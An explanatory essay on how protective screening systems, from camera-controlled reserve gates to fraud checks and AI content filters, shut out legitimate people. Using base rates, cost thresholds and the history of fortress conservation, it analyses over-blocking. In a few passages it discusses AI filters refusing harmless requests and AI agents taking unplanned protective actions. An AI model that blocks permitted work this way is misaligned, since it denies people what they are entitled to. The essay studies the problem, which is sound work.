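# How automated systems built to protect come to shut out legitimate people

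## What it means for a protective system to shut out legitimate people

Many organisations use software to protect something they value. Forest departments watch reserves for poachers, benefit agencies screen claims for fraud, shops compare customers' faces with those of known thieves, and AI companies filter questions that might help someone build a weapon. When such a system cannot tell people who do harm from those who don't, it may shut out legitimate people. These may be a few unlucky individuals or nearly everyone in a group, such as forest gatherers, claimants of one benefit, biologists, or the engineers who defend computer networks.

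An invented example makes the terms easier to define. A path leads into a wildlife reserve through a gate. Poachers use it, and so do people from nearby villages, some of whom have a legal right to gather firewood inside. The forest department puts a camera on the gate, and software decides from each picture whether to unlock it. In one month, people walk up to the gate 1,000 times. Poachers account for 10 of these approaches, villagers coming for firewood for 110, and villagers on the way to a field, a shrine or the next village for 880.

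### The gate in numbers

A *protective objective* is a goal of preventing harm to something valued. The department's is to stop the killing of animals. A *boundary* is any line a system enforces between the people or things it lets through and those it keeps out. Here the boundary is the gate, but it can also surround an account, a payment or a topic. *Legitimate actors* do not cause the harm that the boundary exists to stop, and they have a right or a good reason to be inside it. The firewood gatherers meet both conditions, but a villager with a gathering permit who also sets snares fails the first.

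A camera cannot record a person's intention, so the department needs a *proxy*, an observable sign that stands in for something important that cannot be observed. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, treat this as a general feature of computer systems that judge people. Designers infer something unobservable, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk of reoffending, from properties they can record, and many of the harms that critics call unfair come from a mismatch between the two. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives the example of an employer who judges workers' quality by their past salaries and so carries existing pay gaps by sex and race into the new ranking.

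Real trail cameras have the same problem. According to RESOLVE's *A new publication features TrailGuard AI camera-alert system designed To promote coexistence*, the software for TrailGuard AI, a camera used in Indian tiger reserves, sorts pictures into eight classes. One class is "humans", but none is "poachers", and it is hard to see how one could be. The cameras' alerts did lead to poaching arrests in Dudhwa Tiger Reserve, but the men on the trail there were armed, which is a much better sign of poaching than being human. Hindustan Times' *WhatsApp alerts to flag wildlife movement, poaching as Chhattisgarh tests AI cameras* (2026) describes cameras that officials are testing in Chhattisgarh, in central India. These send officials a WhatsApp message when the software detects an animal or "suspicious human activity", which means somebody has to decide what looks suspicious.

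Suppose the proxy at the invented gate is a cutting tool. Poachers carry blades, firewood gatherers carry axes, and the other villagers carry neither. The software recognises a tool nine times out of ten, and when it does, it keeps the gate locked. Over the month it stops nine of the ten poachers and 99 of the 110 gatherers. Each gatherer it stops is a *false positive*, meaning a legitimate actor, or in other systems a harmless request, that the system treats as harmful.

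The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that the system stops, here 99 out of 990, or 10 percent. *Precision* is the share of stopped cases that were harmful, here 9 out of 108, or about 8 percent. The *base rate* is the share of cases that are harmful before anyone applies a test. It is 1 percent for everybody at the gate and 10 out of 120, or about 8 percent, for people carrying tools. This last figure equals the precision because, among people with tools, the software picks out poachers no better than chance.

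A system that estimates probabilities also needs a *threshold*, the estimated probability of harm above which it acts. With a threshold of 5 percent, the gate stays shut for everyone whose tool the software recognises. With a threshold of 10 percent it opens for all of them, poachers included. (Which setting is better depends on what each kind of mistake costs.)

The lower setting produces *class exclusion*, in which the system stops most members of an identifiable group although most of them do no harm. Nine in ten gathering trips end at a locked gate. If a department published only its overall false positive rate of 10 percent, the figure would be accurate, but readers would not guess from it that the system had stopped most gathering trips.

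### Four explanations for a locked gate

When a protective system shuts out a legitimate person, that person cannot tell why, but the right response depends largely on the reason.

The error she met may have been random. Had the software made all 99 of its mistakes at random, because of glare or a branch that looked like a rifle, about 11 of the 110 gathering trips would have failed, along with about 88 of the 880 others. The people turned away could have come back the next day, when the gate would probably have opened. But an error that follows from a proxy keeps affecting the same people, because they bring an axe each time. A better camera that recognised every axe would shut out the last few gatherers as well.

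Or the department may have known all this and accepted it. A *safety margin* is a band of probably harmless cases that a system blocks on purpose so that it misses fewer harmful ones. If the reserve has six tigers left, a warden might see from the figures that eleven of every twelve people stopped are harmless and keep the threshold at 5 percent anyway. This is still class exclusion, and at the gate it looks the same as class exclusion that nobody noticed. But because someone chose it, that person can be asked for reasons and for some compensation, such as a second path or fixed gathering days.

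Finally, staff may be misusing a protective tool to drive people out. In this case, the warden wants the village gone and has his men use the pictures to fine gatherers whose permits they have already checked. The software may be working perfectly. Making it more accurate would not help the gatherers, and might help the warden find them.

To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would need to know how many harmless people came to the boundary, including those who passed, broken down by group, and how often the same person failed. Those figures help distinguish scattered errors from the exclusion of a whole class. Determining whether the breadth was deliberate also requires the test results the operator had before release, the threshold, and a record of who approved it. Misuse shows up mainly in what staff do after they learn that someone had a right to be there, because an honest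 mistake normally ends at that point. The explanations can also combine. For example, a department may overlook a bad proxy at first, learn of it from complaints, and keep it because a few officials like the result.

### Forms of automation and the scale of responses

The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes three ways to automate a decision. Programmers can write an existing rule into code, or a learning system can either copy judgements that people made in the past or work out its own rule by predicting some outcome. In practice, protective systems take four forms.

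Everyone can read and plan around a fixed rule at the gate, such as "no entry between dusk and dawn", but it shuts out gatherers who set out before dawn in the hot months. A statistical score adds up weighted signs, such as the hour, the tool and the size of the party. Analysts fit the weights to past cases, so what the score predicts depends on which cases they use. According to the chapter, police forces often use arrests as a proxy for crime, although many crimes lead to no arrest and officers choose whom to arrest. A score fitted to rangers' past arrests would likewise predict where rangers make arrests, not necessarily where crimes occur.

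A learned classifier assigns a label directly from an image. Its makers might train it on thousands of images that rangers have marked as suspicious or harmless. It would learn whatever patterns reproduce those marks, so its proxy may be one that nobody wrote down. According to the chapter, such a system can match human decisions in most cases and still make very different errors. An AI agent is a model that pursues a goal through a series of steps, using tools. At the gate, it could look up a permit, message the ranger post, lock the gate and file a complaint. It can check far more than a classifier can, but it can also choose a response that nobody planned.

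In order of increasing severity, a system can log a passage, warn someone, delay the person until a ranger has checked, block the way, expel people who are already inside, or punish them. A false positive that is only logged has almost no effect on a gatherer, but one that leads to expulsion could take away her livelihood. Warnings can also help her. Researchers from Clemson University held village workshops on how TrailGuard AI could alert people gathering firewood to a tiger nearby.

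Camera logs can also lead to arrests. In Similipal, a sanctuary in eastern India, forest staff used camera alerts to identify suspects, obtained a search warrant, raided their homes and arrested four people, as Odisha Today's *AI Cameras Help Nab Four Poachers In Similipal Sanctuary* (2025) reports. They seized three handmade guns, four bows and five arrows. People made the decisions between the alert and the arrests, and each step gave them a chance to catch a mistake. But the number of arrests isn't enough to calculate a false positive rate, which would also require the number of innocent people on the same trails. That number is likely to grow as surveillance expands. The state of Rajasthan has installed 56 surveillance systems and five drones in its reserves and is adding 15 more systems, and The Pioneer's *Rajasthan to use AI surveillance system in wildlife sanctuaries* (2026) gives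 the cameras a range of eight kilometres.

### What changes when the ranger leaves the gate

Before the camera was installed at the invented gate, a ranger stood there who knew most of the gatherers by name. *Street–Level Algorithms* (Alkhatib and Bernstein, 2019) describes how such officials use discretion, declining to enforce a policy exactly as written when doing so would defeat its purpose. An official facing an unfamiliar case can reconsider what the rule should cover before deciding. Software applies the rule it already has, and its makers can change that rule only afterwards, if someone reports the mistake. Facebook's moderators once had to work out, picture by picture, what counted as breastfeeding, whereas an automatic nudity detector just removes the photograph. Automation also narrows the form in which people must give evidence. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*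 recounts how an assessor for a home-care programme recorded that a patient had no foot problems because the patient was an amputee.

Rangers' discretion rests on local knowledge and on unwritten exceptions that everyone knows about. *Ethnography of the Forest Guard* (Vasan, 2002) draws on a year of observation in Himachal Pradesh, in northern India, and on interviews with 24 guards. On duty, the guards said they would have to charge villagers who took wood without permission. At home, they asked what else people could do in a mountain winter. One guard known for being conscientious had built his own house with seven cedars from a protected forest. "The legal and the legitimate do not always coincide," Vasan writes. Guards also had practical reasons for tolerance, since they patrolled alone and needed villagers as witnesses.

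Anwesha Dutta's *The conservation-corruption conundrum*, published by the anti-corruption research centre U4, describes rangers in Assam who saw nothing morally wrong in poor families cutting wood for daily needs, and who relied on those families for news of smugglers. But the same rangers took bribes for access to firewood and called them "fines".

Governments adopt algorithms partly to avoid such problems. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) lists lower costs, better predictions, less bias and more consistent decisions among their aims. Software does treat every gatherer the same way. It can also keep a record. An outsider could count the 99 refusals from a full log of the gate, but not from a ranger's memory. To show which refusals were mistakes, the log would also have to include what each person turned out to be doing. But consistency helps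 the gatherers only if the software is built to recognise their right. Where officials merely tolerated the gathering, a camera records every trip as an offence.

### Who decides who belongs

The villagers' right has been assumed so far, but real rights of this kind are often unsettled. India's Forest Rights Act, published in The Gazette of India as *The Scheduled Tribes and Other Traditional Forest Dwellers (Recognition of Forest Rights)* (2007), entitles forest-dwelling tribes, and others who have lived in and depended on the forest for at least three generations, to collect minor forest produce, including brushwood. The right applies even in sanctuaries and national parks, but it does not cover hunting. A claim starts with the village assembly, passes to a sub-divisional committee and ends with a district committee. In general, no one may evict forest dwellers from land they occupy until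 this procedure is complete.

That can take a long time. IANS's *Tribal Affairs Ministry says 25 lakh titles distributed under Forest Rights Act* (2026) reports that officials had received over 5.4 million claims of all kinds under the Act, including claims to land, by the end of August 2026. They had issued 2.5 million titles and rejected more than 1.8 million claims, and about 1.1 million were still pending. Software that opened a gate only to title-holders would treat everyone with a pending claim as an intruder.

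A rejection may also be overturned. In 2013, about 3,000 families claimed rights to forest resources around Dudhwa. Nitnaware's *A mindless denial* tells most of their story through the Tharu tribe. The district committee rejected the claims in 2021, but in April 2026 the Allahabad High Court set that decision aside and ordered a new hearing. The case was not about cameras, but any list of authorised people that relied on the committee's decision would have excluded these families for five years, on grounds the court then found inadequate.

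Other disputes are unresolved. In May, in *A John Kennedy vs State Of Tamil Nadu* (2026), the Supreme Court of India ordered a programme of evictions from forest land. By November it had received applications about how the Forest Rights Act applies to people living or farming in one of the regions concerned. In Nagarahole, in southern India, the forest department has accused 39 families of the Jenu Kuruba tribe of contempt of court. Bathija, in *Why a contempt petition against Nagarahole's Jenu Kurubas deepens historical injustice*, argues that the state should recognise their customary rights.

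An automated system that decides who may enter also raises the question of why the people who control it are entitled to make those decisions at all. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, say theorists have neglected this question, and in their view public acceptance does not settle it. Whether people accept the rules still matters in practice. *Improving compliance around protected areas through fair administration of rules* notes that coercion can cause conflict and undermine conservation, perhaps especially where local people regard the rules themselves as illegitimate.

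The dispute also changes the statistics. If the department at the invented gate does not recognise the right to gather firewood, and counts gathering as a harm, then all 108 people it stopped were offenders. Its precision is 100 percent and its false positive rate is zero, even though the camera is the same and the same women walk home without wood.

### Kinds of evidence

Evidence about wrongful exclusion comes from largely unconnected fields. Theory can show when a rule against harm will block a whole group, but not how often that happens. The longest record concerns fortress conservation, which protects nature by removing people from an area and keeping them out. Statistical comparisons test whether this exclusion helped the animals. Fieldworkers in reserves observe how staff use cameras and drones, but only in a handful of places. Official inquiries into benefit checks and face recognition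 in shops can obtain internal documents, though usually after the harm has occurred. Trials of stricter eligibility checks come closest to isolating cause and effect.

For AI models, benchmarks count refusals of harmless requests under controlled conditions, records from deployed systems show what happened to real users, and simulations place AI agents in situations where they might take protective action themselves. Work on design and auditing addresses how to find out, before a system goes into use, which legitimate people it would shut out.

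## Theory: why a rule against harm can block a whole group

The camera at the invented gate stopped eleven harmless people for every poacher. A cutting tool is a crude sign of poaching, but even a much better detector would stop mostly harmless people where harm is rare. Suppose a larger reserve receives 100,000 visits a year, of which 100 are harmful. Its detector catches 95 percent of the harmful visits and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. It therefore flags 95 harmful visits and 1,998 harmless ones, so its precision, the share of flagged visits that are harmful, is about 4.5 percent.

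Harmless visits outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1 here, so even 2 percent of the harmless visits is a large number. Catching every poacher would raise the precision only to 4.8 percent. Cutting the false positive rate from 2 percent to 0.1 percent would raise the precision to about 49 percent.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson showed that when attacks are rare, even a low false positive rate can make most alarms false. He considered software that searches computer logs for signs of a break-in, and assumed a small network that logs a million records a day and suffers two attacks that leave ten records each, so 2 records in 100,000 come from attacks. Even a detector that caught every attack would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2 percent would be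 real. Axelsson also cited research on operators in power stations and paper mills, which suggests that most people lose all faith in an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false.

A guard who had searched twenty harmless people in a row would probably lose faith and start letting villagers through. An automatic gate may have no operator to do this, so the software keeps locking it at the same rate.

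### What each mistake costs

Low precision doesn't prove that a system is badly set, because missing a poacher may be much worse than stopping a villager. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out the standard way to weigh the two mistakes, which is to choose the action with the lower expected cost. Let p be the probability that a visitor is harmful, C_FP the cost of a wrongful block (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of a missed harm (a false negative), and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking is a mistake only if the visitor is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Admitting is a mistake only if the visitor is harmful, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

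p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The right-hand side is the threshold, which is 50 percent if both mistakes are equally bad. A warden who sets it at 5 percent, as at the smaller gate, treats one missed poacher as 19 times as bad as one wrongful block.

The rule can justify stopping people who are probably innocent. In Elkan's example, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent card payment and loses $20 by refusing an honest one, because that annoys the customer. If it approves a fraudulent payment, it loses the whole amount, and if it approves an honest one, it earns 2 percent. So the bank should refuse a $100 payment once the probability of fraud passes about 15 percent, and a $1,000 payment once it passes about 4 percent. As a safety margin, it therefore refuses $1,000 payments with a fraud probability between about 4 and 50 percent, even though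 each is more likely to be honest than fraudulent.

All this assumes that p is accurate, but a classifier's raw score may be far off. Because harmful examples are rare, developers sometimes train a classifier on a set in which half the examples are harmful. Elkan derives a formula for adjusting its scores to the real base rate. Without this adjustment, a department could overestimate the danger of a visit a hundredfold. For example, if the true base rate is 1 in 1,000, a raw score of 90 percent corresponds to a probability of harm of about 0.9 percent.

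### When members of a group look alike

The value of p depends on what the system can observe about a person. If it can observe nothing that separates one member of a group from another, every member gets the same p, which is the group's base rate. The rule then admits or blocks the whole group, so no threshold will stop only the harmful members.

In the larger reserve, the base rate is 1 in 1,000. If a missed harm is 500 times as bad as a wrongful block, the threshold is 1 in 501, or about 0.2 percent, and everyone gets in. If it is 10,000 times as bad, the threshold is about 0.01 percent and nobody gets in. The outcome switches at a ratio of 999, so an official who raised the estimate from 900 to 1,100, a change well within the error of any such guess, would block 99,900 harmless visits a year.

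A credential can separate people who otherwise look alike. Suppose the department issues permits, and people with permits make 90 percent of the harmless visits but only 0.9 percent of the harmful ones. Among permit holders, the base rate of harm falls to 1 in 100,000, which is below even the strict threshold of 0.01 percent, so the gate admits them again. The table compares the yearly losses, counting each wrongful block as 1 and each missed harm as 10,000.

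| Policy | Harmful visits admitted | Harmless visits blocked | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everyone | 100 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Block everyone | 0 | 99,900 | 99,900 |
| Admit permit holders only | 0.9 | 9,990 | 18,990 |

The table leaves out the effort of checking permits. Blocking everyone would give a lower total loss only if that effort counted for at least about 0.8 per visit, nearly as much as a wrongful block.

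The permit works only because poachers seldom have one, so it would lose its value if it were easy to forge. Permits also make things worse for honest people who lack one, because the base rate of poaching among visits without a permit rises from 0.1 percent to about 1 percent. With a cost ratio of 500, the rule admitted everyone before permits existed, but now it would block villagers whose claims are still waiting in a district office.

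More data on each visitor may not separate people either, because a sign can mean different things in different groups. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018), Milli, Miller and colleagues imagine an employer who treats grammatical errors in an application as a sign of carelessness. Non-native speakers make such errors for another reason, so qualified non-native speakers get lower estimates than equally qualified native speakers. An axe seen on camera is a misleading sign about firewood gatherers in much the same way. Other data, such as a postcode, may only reveal which group a person belongs to, and the estimate then reflects that group's base rate.

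Finally, suppose the department counts C_FP as zero. The threshold is then also zero, and the optimal policy is to block everyone who might conceivably be harmful. Elkan notes that the same follows whenever a wrongful block is counted as no worse than correctly letting someone in. An organisation that judges its system only by the harms it missed has already set C_FP at zero, even if nobody decided that villagers don't matter.

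### Blame for missed harms

The people who set thresholds may also face different consequences from an error than everyone else does. If a poacher gets in and kills a tiger, it makes the news, and reporters will ask who let the poacher in. A woman who is turned away and walks home without firewood may not complain to anyone, and if she does, she has to prove what she would have done if she had been let in.

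*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) models this imbalance for banks that must report suspicious transactions to the government. A bank pays a fine if it did not report a transaction that prosecutors later prove was money laundering, but it pays nothing for reporting an honest customer. In the model, a moderate fine makes the bank watch its customers and report the suspicious ones. An excessive fine makes it report everyone. The reports then no longer help investigators choose whom to pursue, and the chance of a successful prosecution falls to what it would be with no reports.

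American figures up to 2004 fit this account. Fines by the Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN, rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004, and the number of reports from banks grew more than twice as fast after 2001 as before. But prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999. These are national totals, and the comparison assumes that the amount of laundering stayed roughly constant, which is hard to check because laundering is secret.

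Better-controlled evidence from Italy points the other way. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks before and after inspections and found that inspections increased reporting, and not only of low-quality reports. The two findings are compatible if the Italian banks were still in the range where more pressure improves reporting, which Takáts's model also includes. Penalties for missed harm therefore don't always lead to indiscriminate caution, but very high ones can, particularly when false alarms carry no penalty.

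Officials may react to criticism as banks react to fines. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* models public-spirited officials who make inefficient decisions to keep interest groups quiet and hide their own mistakes. Data on American utility regulators and electricity companies were consistent with the model. But whether a system blocks too many people or too few depends on who can complain effectively. A supermarket that wrongly stopped hundreds of well-off customers would soon get complaints, and might loosen its system too far. Forest gatherers and benefit claimants have less influence, so the pressure is mostly to block more of them.

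### Missing evidence about blocked people

An overcautious department might correct itself if its records showed the mistake, but they usually can't. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju and colleagues describe this difficulty in bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases him. Similarly, a forest department may discover that someone it admitted killed a deer, but it can't observe what someone it turned away would have done. Its records can show that the threshold was too loose, but little in them could show that it was too strict.

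Statistical methods for filling such gaps generally use the people who got in to estimate how similar people would have behaved. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that these methods commonly assume every kind of person had some chance of getting in. That assumption is rarely reasonable when the decision-makers all agree about whom to stop. Class exclusion is the extreme case, because if nobody with an axe ever passes the gate, the records contain no admitted axe carriers to learn from.

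Researchers are still working on the problem. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) discusses new methods for judging a system with data collected under the decisions it is meant to improve. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers cases where officials saw something that is missing from the records, such as a defendant's manner in court. For these cases, it derives only a range of possible answers, and only for a particular way of counting errors. A single answer requires further assumptions, one of which is again that no type of person, as described in the records, was certain to be stopped.

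The direct remedy is to let in a random sample of people whom the system would normally block and watch what happens. This is practical for mild harms, but slow for rare ones. After 3,000 visits without incident, a department could be 95 percent confident that the group's base rate was below about 1 in 1,000. Showing that it was below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 incident-free visits.

### Honest people leave, and offenders adapt

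The people a system screens also change their behaviour. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) models users who become more likely to leave as a system makes more errors about them. The group that suffers more errors shrinks, so its interests carry less weight in the next version of the system, and the gap between the groups grows.

If offenders are more persistent than honest visitors, these departures also raise the base rate. Suppose a missed harm in the larger reserve is 600 times as bad as a wrongful block, which puts the threshold for blocking at about 0.17 percent. The base rate is 0.1 percent, so the rule admits everyone. If the rangers' slow searches at the gate then drive away half of the honest visitors but none of the poachers, the base rate doubles to about 0.2 percent and the rule blocks everybody. A later analyst would find a base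 rate high enough to justify the block, although the searches had raised it.

The threshold formula takes the mix of visitors as given, but a block can change who visits. Kaplow (2011) studied the same issue in courts in *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior*. Courts that accept weaker evidence deter more harmful acts, but they also discourage useful acts that might look harmful. When both effects are counted, the best standard of proof differs greatly from any rule based on the probability of guilt. In a longer article, *Burden of Proof* (2011), Kaplow finds that almost entirely different factors determine it. Strong deterrence favours a wider block than the formula gives, and heavy discouragement of honest people favours a narrower one.

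Offenders who don't leave may learn to look harmless. Milli and colleagues model an institution that publishes a rule for accepting people, who can then pay to change how they appear. The rule accepts anyone whose estimated probability of being a good candidate is above a set bar. If nobody adapted, the most accurate bar would be 50 percent. But bad candidates just below it will pay to get over it, so an institution that cares only about accuracy raises the bar, and good candidates then have to pay too. Milli and colleagues call the average amount a good candidate must pay to be accepted the *social burden*. They prove, under fairly general assumptions about costs, that any bar that is more accurate for the institution than the 50 percent bar also increases this burden.

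The burden is heavier for some groups because their good members may start with worse records or find it harder to improve them. In either case, a higher bar widens the gap between groups. Milli and colleagues illustrate this with 301,536 American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs, so they would have to raise their scores more to meet a higher bar. The scores are real, but the difficulty of gaining a point is an assumption. Some good candidates may decide that meeting the bar is too hard and not apply.

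A poacher might hide his rifle in a sack, so the rangers at the gate start to search every sack and ask for a second document. The poacher buys a forged one, while the gatherer loses a day's work travelling to the district office for the real one.

Much of this burden comes from signs that are easy to fake. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) simulates institutions and users who adapt to one another over many rounds. While strict institutions remain common, good users keep bearing the burden of satisfying them. When moderately strict institutions had a classifier that recognised faking, the strict ones died out and good users were freed from that burden. Bad users also had a reason to improve instead of cheating. The simulation assumes an ideal classifier that catches every fake, but it suggests that organisations should try to make evidence harder to forge before demanding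 more of it.

### What the objective leaves out

AI safety researchers call a closely related failure *negative side effects*. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because its objective gives the vase no value. The paper argues that an objective covering only one aspect of a large environment may amount to indifference to the rest, so a system may cause major disruption for a tiny gain on its task.

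In the threshold rule, anything the objective doesn't mention has a weight of zero. A department that instructs its software to minimise poaching has therefore set C_FP at zero, even if nobody discussed the villagers who gather firewood. The objective then favours keeping out all 99,900 harmless visits if that would prevent a single extra case of poaching.

The department could add a penalty for each gatherer it turns away, but it might forget to add one for the midwife who crosses the reserve at night. Amodei and colleagues raise the same difficulty, since a designer can hardly list everything a robot might break. One alternative they consider is to penalise any change to the environment, compared with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. This could encourage a protective system such as an AI filter to refuse more requests, because refusing looks like doing nothing. Amodei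 and colleagues note that stopping isn't always passive, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may do damage. Similarly, software that only leaves a bolt closed makes a large change if it locks a path that villagers have used for generations.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the argument a mathematical form. In its model, a person cares about several things that compete for limited resources, and a system pursues only some of them. The paper identifies the exact conditions under which pursuing this incomplete goal indefinitely makes the person's overall welfare arbitrarily low. A camera that controls one bolt is far from that limit, but an AI agent with many tools could get closer. Welfare can be higher if the person can revise the goal as results come in. At a gate, such revision depends on whether the people who write the goal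 hear from those it shut out.

### When one missed harm would be catastrophic

The strongest case for broad blocking is that some harms are severe enough to justify a wide margin. If one missed case could kill thousands of people, C_FN is enormous and the threshold is close to zero. Blocking a group may then be right even if 999 of every 1,000 members are harmless and the block is hard on them. This reasoning is most familiar from filters on dangerous knowledge, such as the one Anthropic applies to biology questions.

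Uncertainty about the base rate can strengthen the case for blocking a whole group. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the base rate is 1 in 1,000 and a 90 percent chance that it is 1 in a million. Expected harm depends on the weighted average of the two rates, which is about 1 in 10,000, and nearly all of that comes from the higher rate. Pointing out that the danger is probably tiny is therefore a weak objection to blocking the group.

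Still, the defence depends on numbers that have to be justified, and the base rate of a catastrophe that has never happened is mostly a matter of judgement. A record of 100,000 visits without a disaster is consistent with a rate of zero and with one of about 3 in 100,000, and there is no record at all for a group that the system has always blocked. If credible estimates range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, then how much worse the catastrophe must be than wrongly blocking someone, for blocking to be worthwhile, ranges from about a thousand times to about a million times.

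For a missed harm, the formula should use the average damage done by harmful people who get through, most of whom may fail. If a successful attack would be a billion times as bad as a wrongful block, but only one attacker in 100,000 would succeed, the ratio is 10,000.

The harm from a wrongful block, C_FP, can itself be catastrophic, though defenders of broad blocking often treat it as mere inconvenience. Some of the people blocked may be working to prevent the same catastrophe as the rule. Keeping out vaccine researchers or the engineers who repair vulnerable networks could make a disaster more likely or more deadly. The harm also grows when other organisations block the same people. A customer whom one bank rejects can try another, unless nearly all banks have dropped that type of customer. Just Security's *Treasury Is Taking a More Proactive Approach to Bank De-Risking* quotes the US Treasury's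 concern about "wholesale, indiscriminate decisions about broad categories of customers".

The formula also assumes that a blocked offender does no harm anywhere else. Let q be the share of the harm that the block really prevents. Blocking is then worthwhile only when

p × q × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP.

With a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and a cost ratio of 10,000, the rule blocks the whole group only if q, the share of harm that blocking prevents, is above about 10 percent. If 95 of every 100 blocked poachers kill the same number of animals in the next valley, q is 5 percent. The effective cost ratio then drops from 10,000 to 500, the ratio at which the rule admitted everyone.

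The value of q can even be negative, if the block moves harm to where it is harder to detect. The U.S. Treasury (2023) warned that banks that drop whole categories of customers drive financial activity out of the regulated system. Investigators can then no longer see either the honest customers or the criminals. For a dangerous biological method, q would depend on whether a determined person could find it in a library or get it from another AI model. A filter might stop a careless attacker and barely delay a skilled one, so a single value of q for the whole group could mislead.

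In Takáts's model, the best fine for a bank that fails to report a case falls as money laundering becomes more harmful. The government investigates more when the harm is greater, so an unreported case is more likely to be discovered, and the bank already has more reason to report. Raising the fine as well could push the bank into reporting everyone. This result applies to systems that send alerts to human investigators with limited time, but not directly to systems that block people automatically.

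Even if every input favours blocking everyone over admitting everyone, there may be other options. With the figures in the table, blocking everyone costs a tenth as much as admitting everyone, but five times as much as admitting only permit holders. A department that justifies a block by the size of the possible catastrophe therefore also has to explain why it could not check people at a reasonable cost.

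## The historical record: reserves that removed their inhabitants

Many of the governments that created nature reserves removed everyone living there, including families who had been there for generations, without trying to tell poachers from other people. *Decolonising Conservation Policy* (2020), written by lawyers who have represented evicted communities, describes three features of this approach, known as fortress conservation: the state shuts out local people who depend on the area's plants and animals; rangers patrol the edges, often using force; and only tourism, safari hunting and research are allowed inside.

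These reserves have a much longer record than any computer system. Some of their boundaries are over a century old, so researchers have had time to find out what happened to the people outside.

### How residents became offenders

The United States created Yellowstone, which many regard as the first national park, in 1872. Native Americans had long hunted in the area and travelled through it, but the park's managers came to treat them as intruders, and the army patrolled the park from 1886. Later visitors saw no inhabitants and took the landscape for untouched nature. *Eviction for Conservation* (Brockington and Igoe, 2006) mentions two scholars who struggled to get the US National Park Service to accept the title of their history of Native Americans at Yellowstone, *Restoring a Presence*.

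Colonial governments set up game reserves across Africa and Asia, and many states kept and extended them after independence. States used the law to turn residents into offenders in stages, first by declaring the land empty. Colonial law treated farming as the main proof of ownership, an idea that *Decolonising Conservation Policy* traces partly to John Locke. Hunting, gathering and grazing left no fields, so officials could classify a forest as unoccupied while people were living in it.

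Next, the state made customary use illegal. A man who snared an antelope to feed his family might now be breaking the same law as a commercial poacher. The lawyers argue that colonial governments blamed subsistence hunting and shifting cultivation for damage that colonial exploitation had caused.

Many reserves then banned people from being there. A person's presence had been weak evidence of poaching, since most people in a forest are doing something else. The ban made presence itself an offence, so guards no longer needed to find a snare or a carcass. Governments also armed the guards. A guard who met a stranger in thick forest then had seconds to decide whether the person was dangerous, and could kill someone harmless by mistake.

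Local people sometimes wanted reserves. Brockington and Igoe report that Tswana leaders in Botswana lobbied for the Moremi Game Reserve to keep out Afrikaans hunters, though San groups in the area suffered from it.

### Mkomazi and the search for other cases

*Fortress Conservation* (2002), Dan Brockington's book about the Mkomazi Game Reserve in northern Tanzania, made the term "fortress conservation" widely known. The government removed herders and tens of thousands of their animals from Mkomazi in the late 1980s. A small charity, the George Adamson Wildlife Preservation Trust, helped keep the herders out, and its supporters called the reserve a restored wilderness.

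Brockington measured the harm partly through twenty years of records from cattle markets. One market collapsed after the evictions, which badly damaged the local economy. Herders also began to sell a far higher share of their female animals, which families usually keep for breeding unless they have little choice. Calves died more often than in herds elsewhere in East Africa. Some husbands tried to pass the losses on to their wives by taking the women's own earnings. None of this would have appeared in the reserve's records, because it happened outside the boundary.

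To find out how common such evictions were, Brockington and Igoe collected every report they could find of people being moved out of a protected area. From 2004 they searched books, articles, unpublished reports and student theses, beginning with the bibliographies of earlier collections. They found 246 works covering 184 protected areas. They read only English-language works, and more than 60 of the reports came from southern and eastern Africa, the region they knew best.

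Most of the evictions Brockington and Igoe found were in Africa, South and South-East Asia and North America. Reports from South America were rare, perhaps because the laws there were more tolerant or officials enforced them less. They also found very few reports from the former Soviet Union, but they don't believe that such a brutal regime left people in place. A region may lack reports because it had no evictions or because nobody studied it.

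They judge this literature harshly. Of the 220 studies of particular places, 105 did little more than mention the removal, and only 55 examined in detail what happened to people's livelihoods. The 184 areas were a tiny share of the more than 100,000 that then existed, although they made up most of the strictly protected land in many parts of Africa. Few reports gave the number of people removed, and one researcher's estimates for the whole of Africa ranged from 900,000 to 14.4 million.

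So the review can't show how often reserves expelled people, but the better studies agree that eviction caused serious harm. Brockington and Igoe suggest that the best may be McLean and Straede's study of Tharu villagers in Nepal, about 2,000 of whom had to leave an enclave in Royal Chitwan National Park between 1994 and 1999. Unusually, McLean and Straede worked with the villagers before and after the move. The Tharu had expected their lives to improve, but afterwards they had poor soil and no access to the forest, and they lived three hours from water.

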